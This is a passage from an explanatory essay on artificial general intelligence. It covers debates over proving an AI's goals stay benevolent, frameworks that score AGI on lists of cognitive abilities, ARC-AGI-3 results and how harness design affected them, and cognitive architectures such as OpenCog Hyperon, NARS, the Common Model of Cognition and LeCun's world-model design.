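Yudkowsky had already answered part of this in a comment that Goertzel quoted in March. He wanted to prove that the AI "will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs" and will preserve this property when it modifies itself, not that the physical outcome would be good. Goertzel accepted the distinction but thought that a proof of good intentions was mainly useful as a step towards a proof of good results. He is right that people care about results, but physicists rarely overturn a theory's predictions in conditions where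 they have tested it thoroughly. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, and a proof that allows a margin for error could survive a similar revision of physics. The objection is stronger for a superintelligence, which might look for conditions that nobody has tested.

Goertzel also thought human values were too vague and changeable for anyone to formalise. He wrote that people understand them largely through experience and empathy, so an AGI would learn them best by living among people, and the outcome of that process is hard to guarantee. Supporters of proof can reply that many useful properties, such as never running a program without authorisation, are much simpler than human values. This answers the objection for those properties, but nobody has a similar answer for benevolence as a whole.

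Finally, he strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power must be partly unpredictable. He cited neuroscience and his own design work but gave no proof. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* reaches a similar conclusion from Gödel's and Turing's theorems. But a partly unpredictable system can still be predictable in some respects. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but a programmer can prove that all its moves are legal. A similar proof for an AGI would require rules for its behavior as precise as the rules of chess, and nobody has written such rules for most of what an AGI might do.

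### Absolute and conditional guarantees

An absolute guarantee would depend on no assumptions about the machine or the world, and Goertzel's example of aliens is enough to show that none is possible. Rice's theorem rules out a general checker for arbitrary programs, and by Löb's theorem an AI can't prove within its own proof system that everything the system proves is true. But Dalrymple and colleagues propose a conditional guarantee for a system designed with the proof in mind, which both theorems allow. The builders have to restrict what the system can do or keep its checker fixed, and state what they assume about the proof system and the hardware.

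The less mathematical objections are more damaging to a conditional guarantee. If nobody can define benevolence formally, nobody can prove a theorem about it, whatever else they assume. This problem is far more serious for the guarantee the Singularity Institute wanted than for one about a DNA synthesis machine. A conditional guarantee is also no protection if nobody can find the proof or if the design is too expensive to run. These obstacles may shrink as AI gets better at finding proofs.

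Yampolskiy would reject even a practical conditional guarantee if there were any chance that its assumptions were false, because he considers no risk of extinction acceptable. Goertzel's plan to build early systems and study them would also fail that standard.

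## General intelligence as a list of cognitive abilities

Goertzel proposed building AI in stages and studying each one. This approach requires a way to tell what the latest system still lacks. Researchers led by the Center for AI Safety and by Google DeepMind have each tried to provide one by listing the abilities that make up human intelligence and describing how to test AI systems for them.

### How psychologists get from test scores to abilities

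To find out which abilities people have, psychologists give a large group many different tests and see which scores rise and fall together. The correlation between two tests is 1 if their scores do this perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a thousand adults take two verbal tests, vocabulary and history, and two spatial tests, mental rotation (imagining a shape turned round) and paper folding. The correlation might be 0.64 between the two verbal tests and between the two spatial tests, but only 0.32 between any verbal test and any spatial one.

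Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain these correlations. Two are enough here, and a psychologist might name them "knowledge" and "spatial ability". If each test has a correlation of 0.8 with its own factor, two tests of the same factor will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8, which is 0.64. For tests of different factors to have a correlation of 0.32, the factors must have a correlation of 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.32. So people who know more also tend to be better at spatial tasks, and the psychologist can explain this with a more general factor that influences both.

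The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory describes human intelligence in the same way but with far more tests. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, as Fourati (2025) explains in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory.

### An AGI score out of 100

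*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and his colleagues base the list on CHC theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They aren't neutral judges of the theory, since one of them, Kevin McGrew, wrote several of the works they cite for it, but they do refer readers to its critics.

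| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
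| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

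Each ability consists of narrower ones. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding what other people know are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the test-taker has to work out the rule after being told only whether each attempt was right.

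Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed set of questions. Testers can use the best questions available and reword them to catch a system trained on published tests. This makes the score harder to inflate, but two testers may give the same system different scores.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they stop learning when training ends. Users compensate by putting everything relevant into the context window, the text a model can consider at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which strength in one ability hides weakness in another. They say this workaround takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

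Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, and Laura Hiscott discuss each gap in the article *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They think memory storage needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models, while ordinary engineering should be enough for the rest. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for avoiding invented facts and gave false answers to over 30% of the questions in one test. But Anthropic's Claude models invented answers far less often, so not all the leading systems had that weakness. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

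### What the average hides

GPT-5 scores over 50% overall despite its zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can mislead in this way. They say a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. Their total doesn't reflect that limit, because a perfect score for mathematics can offset a zero for memory storage.

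The geometric mean does reflect it. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, each taken as a percentage of full marks. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero, even though GPT-5 improved on seven of the ten abilities. The result is also extremely sensitive to very low scores. If GPT-5 had earned 1% of the marks for memory storage instead of none, its geometric mean would be about 39%, while its ordinary average would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

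Fourati proposes a compromise based on a family of averages. For a chosen number p, raise each score to the power p, average the results, then take the root that reverses the power:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and the lower p is, the more the weakest scores count. Fourati averages Mₚ over p from −1 to 1, which gives scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 score is based on an ordinary average of 58% instead of the published 57%.

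This measure records progress while penalising gaps, but it has problems too. Fourati replaces each zero score with a tiny positive number, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% therefore depends on the number he chose, and would be 8% if that number were a thousand times smaller.

The result also depends on how finely the list is divided. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 5%, because it got zero for adaptation, which is worth one point in a hundred. GPT-5 also scored 30% for speed despite getting zero on seven of its ten parts. Almost any system, and probably many people, would score close to zero on a long enough list.

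Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. But the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 score measure different things, and their similarity may be a coincidence. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test whether a system remembers what it learned last week, for example. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026. The ten separate scores are more informative than any of these averages.

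### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). They add two faculties that combine these, problem solving and social cognition. They don't calculate a total score across the ten.

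The two teams divide intelligence differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give up to ten points for speed, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Burnell's team also treats knowledge as part of memory. It gives attention and metacognition their own headings, and Hendrycks's team does not. If general intelligence had one natural set of components, the two lists should agree more closely.

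Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage test. Testers give the AI system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent organisation checks the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Finally, they draw up a profile showing the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

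Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven. In either case, most people would fall below the median on at least one faculty, although humans are the standard example of general intelligence.

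Because Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave mechanisms out of their framework, it doesn't separate short-term from long-term memory as psychologists do. They regard that division as a feature of the human brain that an AI may not share, so they would measure only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately.

An assistant that keeps a diary in a text file and reads it every morning has a memory, by this standard, if it correctly answers questions about last week. It might also pass several of Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tests, yet they say that looking things up in a database can't replace an integrated memory. Their criticism of such contortions is about how a system does a task, but their tests measure whether it can. Burnell and colleagues have a related difficulty, because a system that searches the internet during a history test isn't showing what it remembers.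 They suggest letting the human participants use the same tools.

Their paper includes only profiles of imaginary systems. To get the missing tests built, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition in March 2026 with Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It offered $200,000 for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on 1 June. One entrant describes a test of executive functions in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026). The competition covers only half the faculties, however, and a profile also requires human scores. Hendrycks and colleagues have also been slow to add results for their framework. In August 2026, the website for their definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

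### Does a missing ability rule out general intelligence?

Both teams treat a serious weakness in any listed ability as evidence that a system isn't general. This is partly a matter of definition, since a system that can't remember yesterday doesn't match what adults can do. But a well-educated woman blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, so her geometric mean would be zero, the same as GPT-4's. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

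But a person who could form no new memories would struggle in most jobs. Some gaps therefore matter much more than others, but neither list ranks them. Hendrycks and colleagues give all ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, which they call one of many reasonable choices. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects a system's work in the real world.

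Another problem is that factor analysis detects only differences between people. If all thousand adults in the earlier example could say what they had for breakfast, their scores would be identical and could not correlate with anything. Factor analysis would therefore miss any ability that every adult has to the same degree, even though a machine might lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues do include tasks that nearly everyone would pass, such as recalling yesterday's conversation, but they can't use factor analysis to check whether they have thought of all such tasks.

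People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but this correlation may not hold for machines. An examiner who sees a student solve calculus problems has little need to check that she can remember last week. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. We can therefore learn much less from a few tests about a machine than about a person.

A test may also measure something different in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott cite Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the problems were given as written descriptions instead of pictures, and with the descriptions they did better than most people. Someone who saw only the picture results might conclude that the models couldn't reason, when they mainly had trouble seeing the pictures.

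Tests can also overstate a system's ability. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of general intelligence, reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the foundation's earlier puzzles without being given it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of material from those puzzles. A high score might then reflect practice on similar puzzles more than an ability to handle new ones.

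Even if the tests are accurate, passing them all doesn't guarantee general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and test only in English, and Burnell and colleagues expect AI to develop abilities that don't fit their list. A system might also pass a memory test and a planning test but fail to use what it remembers when planning. Both teams recognise that abilities work together, and Burnell and colleagues say their tests can't replace trials of a whole system on the job it will do.

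### How long a missing ability stays missing

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored zero on reasoning, memory storage, visual processing and auditory processing. GPT-5, released in 2025, made substantial progress on three of these abilities but none on memory storage.

A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of simple games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the aim. The foundation designed the games to test four components of intelligence: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private.

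The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who were new to the game, with a quadratic penalty for extra actions. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a system that takes twice as many actions as people did gets 25% of the credit for a level. A system could therefore finish every game this way and still score 25%.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. It concludes that even the latest reasoning models had limited ability to deal with unfamiliar subjects, and calls this a key reason they fell short of AGI. GPT-5.5 did no better, scoring 0.43% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

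Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each position and passes its action back to the game.

The harnesses differ mainly in what information they let the model keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out much of the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score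 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with that harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

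The standard harness is useful for showing how well models manage with the same minimal support, and the other for showing what a model can do with the memory features its developer provides. But someone who saw only Sol's 7.8% could easily have concluded that it couldn't explore or plan. Part of the problem was memory, because Sol kept losing its earlier reasoning.

The harness doesn't explain all of the progress, because the best score with the standard harness rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months. Astra wrote itself compact notes on object positions, the rules it had inferred and its planned steps, which suggests that it was building a usable model of each game. It is harder to tell how much practice on similar games helped, since keeping the test games private only prevents a developer from training on those exact games.

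ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The 99.9% run was still expensive, at $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

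A low score can show what a system fails to do in a particular test, but it is weak evidence that later systems will fail too. Memory storage may be a more lasting gap. Keeping its reasoning during a game helped Astra a great deal, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system can remember and use what it learned weeks earlier.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC Prize's four components, but ARC Prize does not claim that it has reached AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize is considering how to test for open-ended innovation next.

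## Building general intelligence from cognitive parts

Building a machine with the abilities on these lists requires choosing mechanisms and deciding what passes between them. The main designs differ widely in what passes between mechanisms. In Goertzel's OpenCog, every mechanism works on a large shared memory, while Wang's NARS is a single reasoning process designed for a constant shortage of time and knowledge. The Common Model of Cognition sends everything through a small working memory. Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal connects neural networks that plan by predicting what will happen.

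### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog launched in 2008, but its developers found it slow and hard to use and eventually rewrote it almost from scratch as Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the new system. Its central component is the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links that the team calls Atoms. A node might represent a mug, and a link might record that the mug is on a shelf. Links can also point to other links, so the network can store a statement about a statement, such as "Anna believes the mug is on the shelf". Programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, consist of rules for rewriting parts of the Atomspace. These programs are Atoms too, so one program can inspect or change another.

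The mechanisms cooperate by reading the Atomspace and writing their results back into it. These are some of the mechanisms in CogPrime, the team's default plan for a mind:

| Mechanism | What it does | How another mechanism can help |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) | Draws uncertain conclusions from observations and stored knowledge | Attention values show which lines of inference to skip |
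| Evolutionary learning | Varies small programs and keeps the ones that meet given criteria | Simulation tests candidate programs cheaply |
| Economic attention (ECAN) | Spreads importance values from Atom to Atom | Inference finds new links for importance to spread along |
| Concept creation | Combines existing concepts into new ones | Inference estimates whether a new concept is useful |
| Goal refinement | Creates, merges and drops subgoals | Concept creation supplies material for new subgoals |

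Working memory consists of the Atoms whose short-term importance is above a certain threshold, so it is not a separate store. Neural networks handle most of the vision, hearing and movement, and large language models can help with language and everyday reasoning.

### Fetching a mug from an unfamiliar kitchen

Suppose someone asks a robot running a finished version of this design to fetch a mug from a kitchen it has never seen. Neural networks turn the camera images into Atoms for a counter, a kettle, a fridge and six closed cupboards, with links recording where everything is. Goal refinement splits the request into finding a mug, picking it up and carrying it back. The "mug" Atom becomes important, and ECAN spreads some of its importance to related Atoms such as "cupboard" and "kettle". The pattern on the floor tiles gets almost no importance, so it stays out of working memory.

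An index of the robot's past experiences retrieves memories of similar kitchens. In most of those kitchens, people kept mugs near the kettle, so PLN infers that the cupboard above the kettle is the best place to look. The action selection component selects opening that cupboard as the next action. A MeTTa program plans the movement, and a neural network computes how to move the arm.

But the door has no handle, none of the robot's stored procedures opens it, and further inference about handles doesn't help. Evolutionary learning can now try variations on those procedures, while simulation rules out any that would knock over the kettle. One of the remaining variations, pressing the edge of the door, releases a latch, and the mug is inside. Concept creation can then add "push-latch cupboard" to the Atomspace, and PLN can use that concept at the next door without a handle.

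This is how the parts ought to work together. Goertzel and his team have not reported a robot that does all of it.

### Cognitive synergy

The stuck door is an example of what Goertzel calls cognitive synergy, in which processes that control the same system help each other past bottlenecks. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) suggests that any general intelligence with realistic computing power may need this synergy. Such a system would create knowledge in different ways for different kinds of memory, such as facts, procedures and experiences. Each of these methods would face an explosively growing number of possibilities and would need the others to reduce it.

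For example, suppose PLN can draw any of 20 inferences at each step and needs five steps to work out where the mug is. It has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible chains to search. If attention values narrow the choice to four inferences per step, only 1,024 chains remain. PLN might take far too long to find the mug without ECAN, which could never find it alone.

Goertzel expresses synergy as an inequality. When a process is stuck, translating the problem into a form another process can use, running that process and translating the result back must take fewer resources than continuing without help. The processes also need access to each other's internal states, according to *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), which makes it hard to build such a system from existing programs that exchange only finished answers. According to a text on the website of IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute,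 separate groups of researchers developed these algorithms from different principles and tuned them for different tasks. The text calls making them cooperate the "secret sauce" of human-level AGI.

*Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) uses synergy to explain why researchers struggle to measure how close they are to AGI. If most of the benefit comes from interactions between parts, a system with half its parts may have far less than half the ability of the finished one, and a test of one part may show almost no progress. This could well be true, but it would also excuse almost any disappointing result, since a nearly finished good design could score no better than one that will never work.

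Goertzel offered a more testable version in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* in August 2026. He allows that performance might jump when all 20 key mechanisms are working, in a way it wouldn't with any 19, but he expects a worthwhile mechanism to improve some measures as soon as it is added, even if it makes others worse. For example, slow, deliberate reasoning should help with hard problems but may delay simple reactions. He wants to add one mechanism at a time, compare the new system with the old one under matched conditions, and reject the mechanism if tuning brings no gain.

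With three mechanisms, his team would test all eight combinations, including the system with none of them. This separates the effect of each mechanism from the effect of combining them. Suppose a system scores 10 with neither reasoning nor attention, 12 with reasoning alone, 11 with attention alone and 30 with both. If the separate gains of 2 and 1 simply added up, the score with both would be 13, so the other 17 points come from synergy. Twenty mechanisms have over a million combinations, far too many to test, but the team could remove one mechanism at a time from the full system and see how much the score falls.

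### What OpenCog has achieved

The published demonstrations are much more modest than the design. According to DynaPsych's *Table of Contents*, an index of Goertzel's papers, an early partial version controlled virtual pets and drew new conclusions from facts extracted from text. *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, 2011) described its use with virtual agents and robots but still presented synergy as a hypothesis. The case for the complete design was also theoretical. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Ke and colleagues) sketched a qualitative argument about what a fully built and educated system could do.

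By 2023, developers had used Atomspaces to control simple agents in Minecraft and to play Pong. OpenCog also handled some of the memory and semantics for Grace, an eldercare robot whose conversation relied partly on large language models. The hardest problem for PLN was deciding which inferences to make, as in the kitchen example. In the next phase, Goertzel and colleagues planned to have the system look for patterns in its own successful inferences and use them to guide harder ones, which they said would need a lot of data and computing power. They admitted that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of developers.

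IT Brief UK reports that SingularityNET, Goertzel's company, has since released the Hyperon framework as open-source software. In 2026, the team was also building OmegaClaw, which surrounds a large language model with Atomspace memory, pattern matching and reasoning. Goertzel describes it as "not yet an AGI" and says his team still lacks the tests it needs to compare successive versions. So 18 years after OpenCog's launch, synergy remains plausible, but Goertzel, its main proponent, has not measured it in his own system.

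### NARS

Wang worked with Goertzel on Novamente, OpenCog's predecessor, but his own design, NARS, has far fewer mechanisms. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A real mind never has every relevant fact or enough time to use all the facts it has. Wang therefore doesn't count AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, as intelligent, and NARS isn't an attempt to approximate it.

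His book *Rigid Flexibility* (2006) sets out the logic. NARS gives each belief two numbers, based on how much evidence there is. If w⁺ of w relevant observations support a belief, then

frequency = w⁺ / w and confidence = w / (w + 1).

A robot that had seen mugs near the kettle in three kitchens out of four would believe that mugs belong there with a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If it then saw them there in nine of the next ten kitchens, the frequency would rise to about 0.86 and the confidence to about 0.93. Confidence can approach 1 but never reach it, so new evidence can change any belief about the world, which is why Wang calls the system "non-axiomatic".

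NARS stores its beliefs under concepts such as "mug", together with its current tasks: information to absorb, questions to answer and goals to achieve. In each cycle, it picks a concept, then a task and a related belief, applies any inference rules that fit, and returns the conclusions to memory. It is more likely to pick items with a high priority, but it can pick any of them. Priorities fade over time, and when the memory is full, NARS removes the items with the lowest priority. If someone needs an answer quickly, NARS gives the best one it has found and can improve it later. NARS therefore combines attention and reasoning in one cycle, while OpenCog has separate mechanisms for them.

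In *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023) tested OpenNARS for Applications, a version of NARS, against Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. NARS was competitive in several small simulated environments, especially where actions had partly random results. This is a respectable result for a system built around reasoning, but Q-learning dates from 1989, and the environments were tiny compared with the problems that large neural networks now handle.

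### The Common Model of Cognition

Soar, ACT-R and Sigma are attempts to describe a whole mind as a computer program. John Laird and his colleagues began Soar in the 1980s. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R and used it to explain how people learn and remember. In *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out what the three systems had in common, which researchers now call the Common Model of Cognition.

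The model has perception, motor control, a short-term working memory and two long-term memories. Declarative memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds rules about what to do. Perception might put "closed cupboard" into working memory next to the goal of finding a mug. A rule that matches both could then put "open the cupboard" into the part of working memory that motor control reads. Goertzel and colleagues reproduce the model's assumptions, including that a human mind takes about 50 milliseconds to select each action. At that rate, it would select about 1,200 actions in a minute of thought. Plans are supposed to emerge from a long series of these steps, so the model has no separate planner.

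OpenCog's mechanisms can use anything in a very large shared memory, but modules in the Common Model communicate only through working memory. The three systems still differ on some points. Soar, for example, stores facts separately from memories of events, while ACT-R has one declarative memory for both. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025), Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Andrea Stocco suggest that a mind could reason about its own thinking if working memory held descriptions of its abilities and processes. The existing machinery could then reason about these descriptions as it does about anything else.

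Stocco and colleagues (2021) tested the Common Model against brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They matched its parts to brain regions, then compared the connections it predicted with those predicted by six other designs. The Common Model explained the activity best on every task. This is good evidence that it captures something about people, but the best design for a machine may be quite different.

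People have also used Soar for practical work. In October 1997, a Soar program with more than 5,000 rules flew simulated aircraft in a military exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours. It could carry out most of the missions the US military flies with fixed-wing aircraft, and could take new orders in flight. However, people had to write its rules, and the rules were no use outside military aviation.

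More recent Soar research gets some of this knowledge from language models. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk et al., 2024) describes a simulated robot learning household jobs such as tidying a kitchen. The robot asks a language model for several suggestions, and a Soar program rejects or repairs those that don't suit the robot or the room. Without supervision, the robot achieved 77% to 94% of what its tasks required, and it achieved 100% when a person could approve or reject its choices. The field remains active, and *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures Editorial* (Lebiere, 2025) introduces a journal issue on it.

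### LeCun's world-model architecture

LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, also wants a system of designed parts, but he wants training to supply what they contain. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes six modules:

- perception estimates the current state of the world;
- the world model predicts how actions would change that state;
- the cost module scores how undesirable a state is, using both hard-wired terms and a trained prediction of future costs;
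- short-term memory stores states and their costs;
- the actor proposes actions;
- the configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

For a familiar task, the actor can respond directly to the perception module's output. Otherwise the system plans. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module adds up the costs. Because the modules are neural networks, the system can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the total cost, then adjust the whole sequence to reduce that total. It repeats this until the plan is good enough, carries out the first action or two, and plans again from the new state.

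LeCun doesn't want the world model to predict every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move and a robot rarely needs that information. He proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which converts images into compact descriptions and predicts the next description, leaving out unpredictable detail.

He published this as a proposal, without a working system. Three years later, he and his colleagues at Meta built part of it in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a robot arm's movements change a scene. The network could then control a robot arm to handle objects in two laboratories it had not seen in training. The arm picked up a cup and put it elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a controller trained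 to imitate people, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts.

This is the closest any of the four designs has come to the kitchen task on a real robot, and it supports LeCun's view that a learned world model is useful for planning. But the robot took about 16 seconds to plan each action, and its developers gave it pictures of the goal and the intermediate stages. In the full design, the system would have to work out the goal and stages for itself. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company to develop world models.

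### The argument for scale

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thinks the history of AI counts against building human ideas about how minds work into AI systems. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he describes how researchers have repeatedly put their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then slows, and eventually someone does better with a general method that keeps improving as computing power gets cheaper. He considers search and learning the two methods of this kind, and draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

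DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned partly from human games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 100 games to 0 a year later. But it still had a designed part, a search procedure that looks ahead through possible moves. Silver and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with this search and 3,055 with its neural network alone. With a gap that large, the weaker player would almost never win.

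So Sutton's lesson is a better argument against hand-written knowledge than against parts. He proposed a set of parts himself in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), written with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. It describes an agent made up of perception, a means of choosing actions, estimates of future reward and a model of how the world changes, which looks rather like LeCun's design. The lesson applies most strongly to Soar's thousands of aviation rules. Goertzel can reply that evolutionary learning and PLN are also general methods and have so far lacked enough computing power, but he would need to show that they improve with more of it.

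Large language models have done well on a kind of task that was expected to need a separate component. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that these models "fail badly at purely formal reasoning" and proposed connecting them to PLN. Two years later, GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment. Its developers achieved this mainly by training models to reason at length, without a logic engine like PLN.

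By September 2026, some people thought this approach had already produced AGI. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Goertzel, who co-founded the society's conference, had said in May that scaling language models would not reach full human-level AGI. He claimed in the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026) that serious AGI researchers understand this, which overstates their agreement.

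### Designed parts around a trained model

Developers who rely on scale also turn a language model into an agent by adding parts such as a store of notes, tools and sometimes a separate planning step. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2024) uses the older cognitive architectures to classify these parts. For example, it treats the model's current input as working memory and stored records of past events as long-term memory.

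*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) tested whether such parts matter by putting 25 characters controlled by a language model into a simulated village. Each character kept a record of its experiences, periodically drew general conclusions from them, and made plans. The researchers interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. On the resulting scale, the full system scored 29.9, a version that couldn't draw general conclusions scored 26.9, and one without any of the three parts scored 21.2. These scores don't show whether the characters were capable, only how believable they were. *MIRROR* (2025) reports that the way MIRROR's parts are organised improves an AI's performance, and that the gain doesn't come merely from borrowing ideas from psychology.

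Two systems already described provide stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues' programming agent more than doubled its score without any change to its language model, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that managed its memory. The second result also supports Goertzel and Wigmore's point about testing parts separately.

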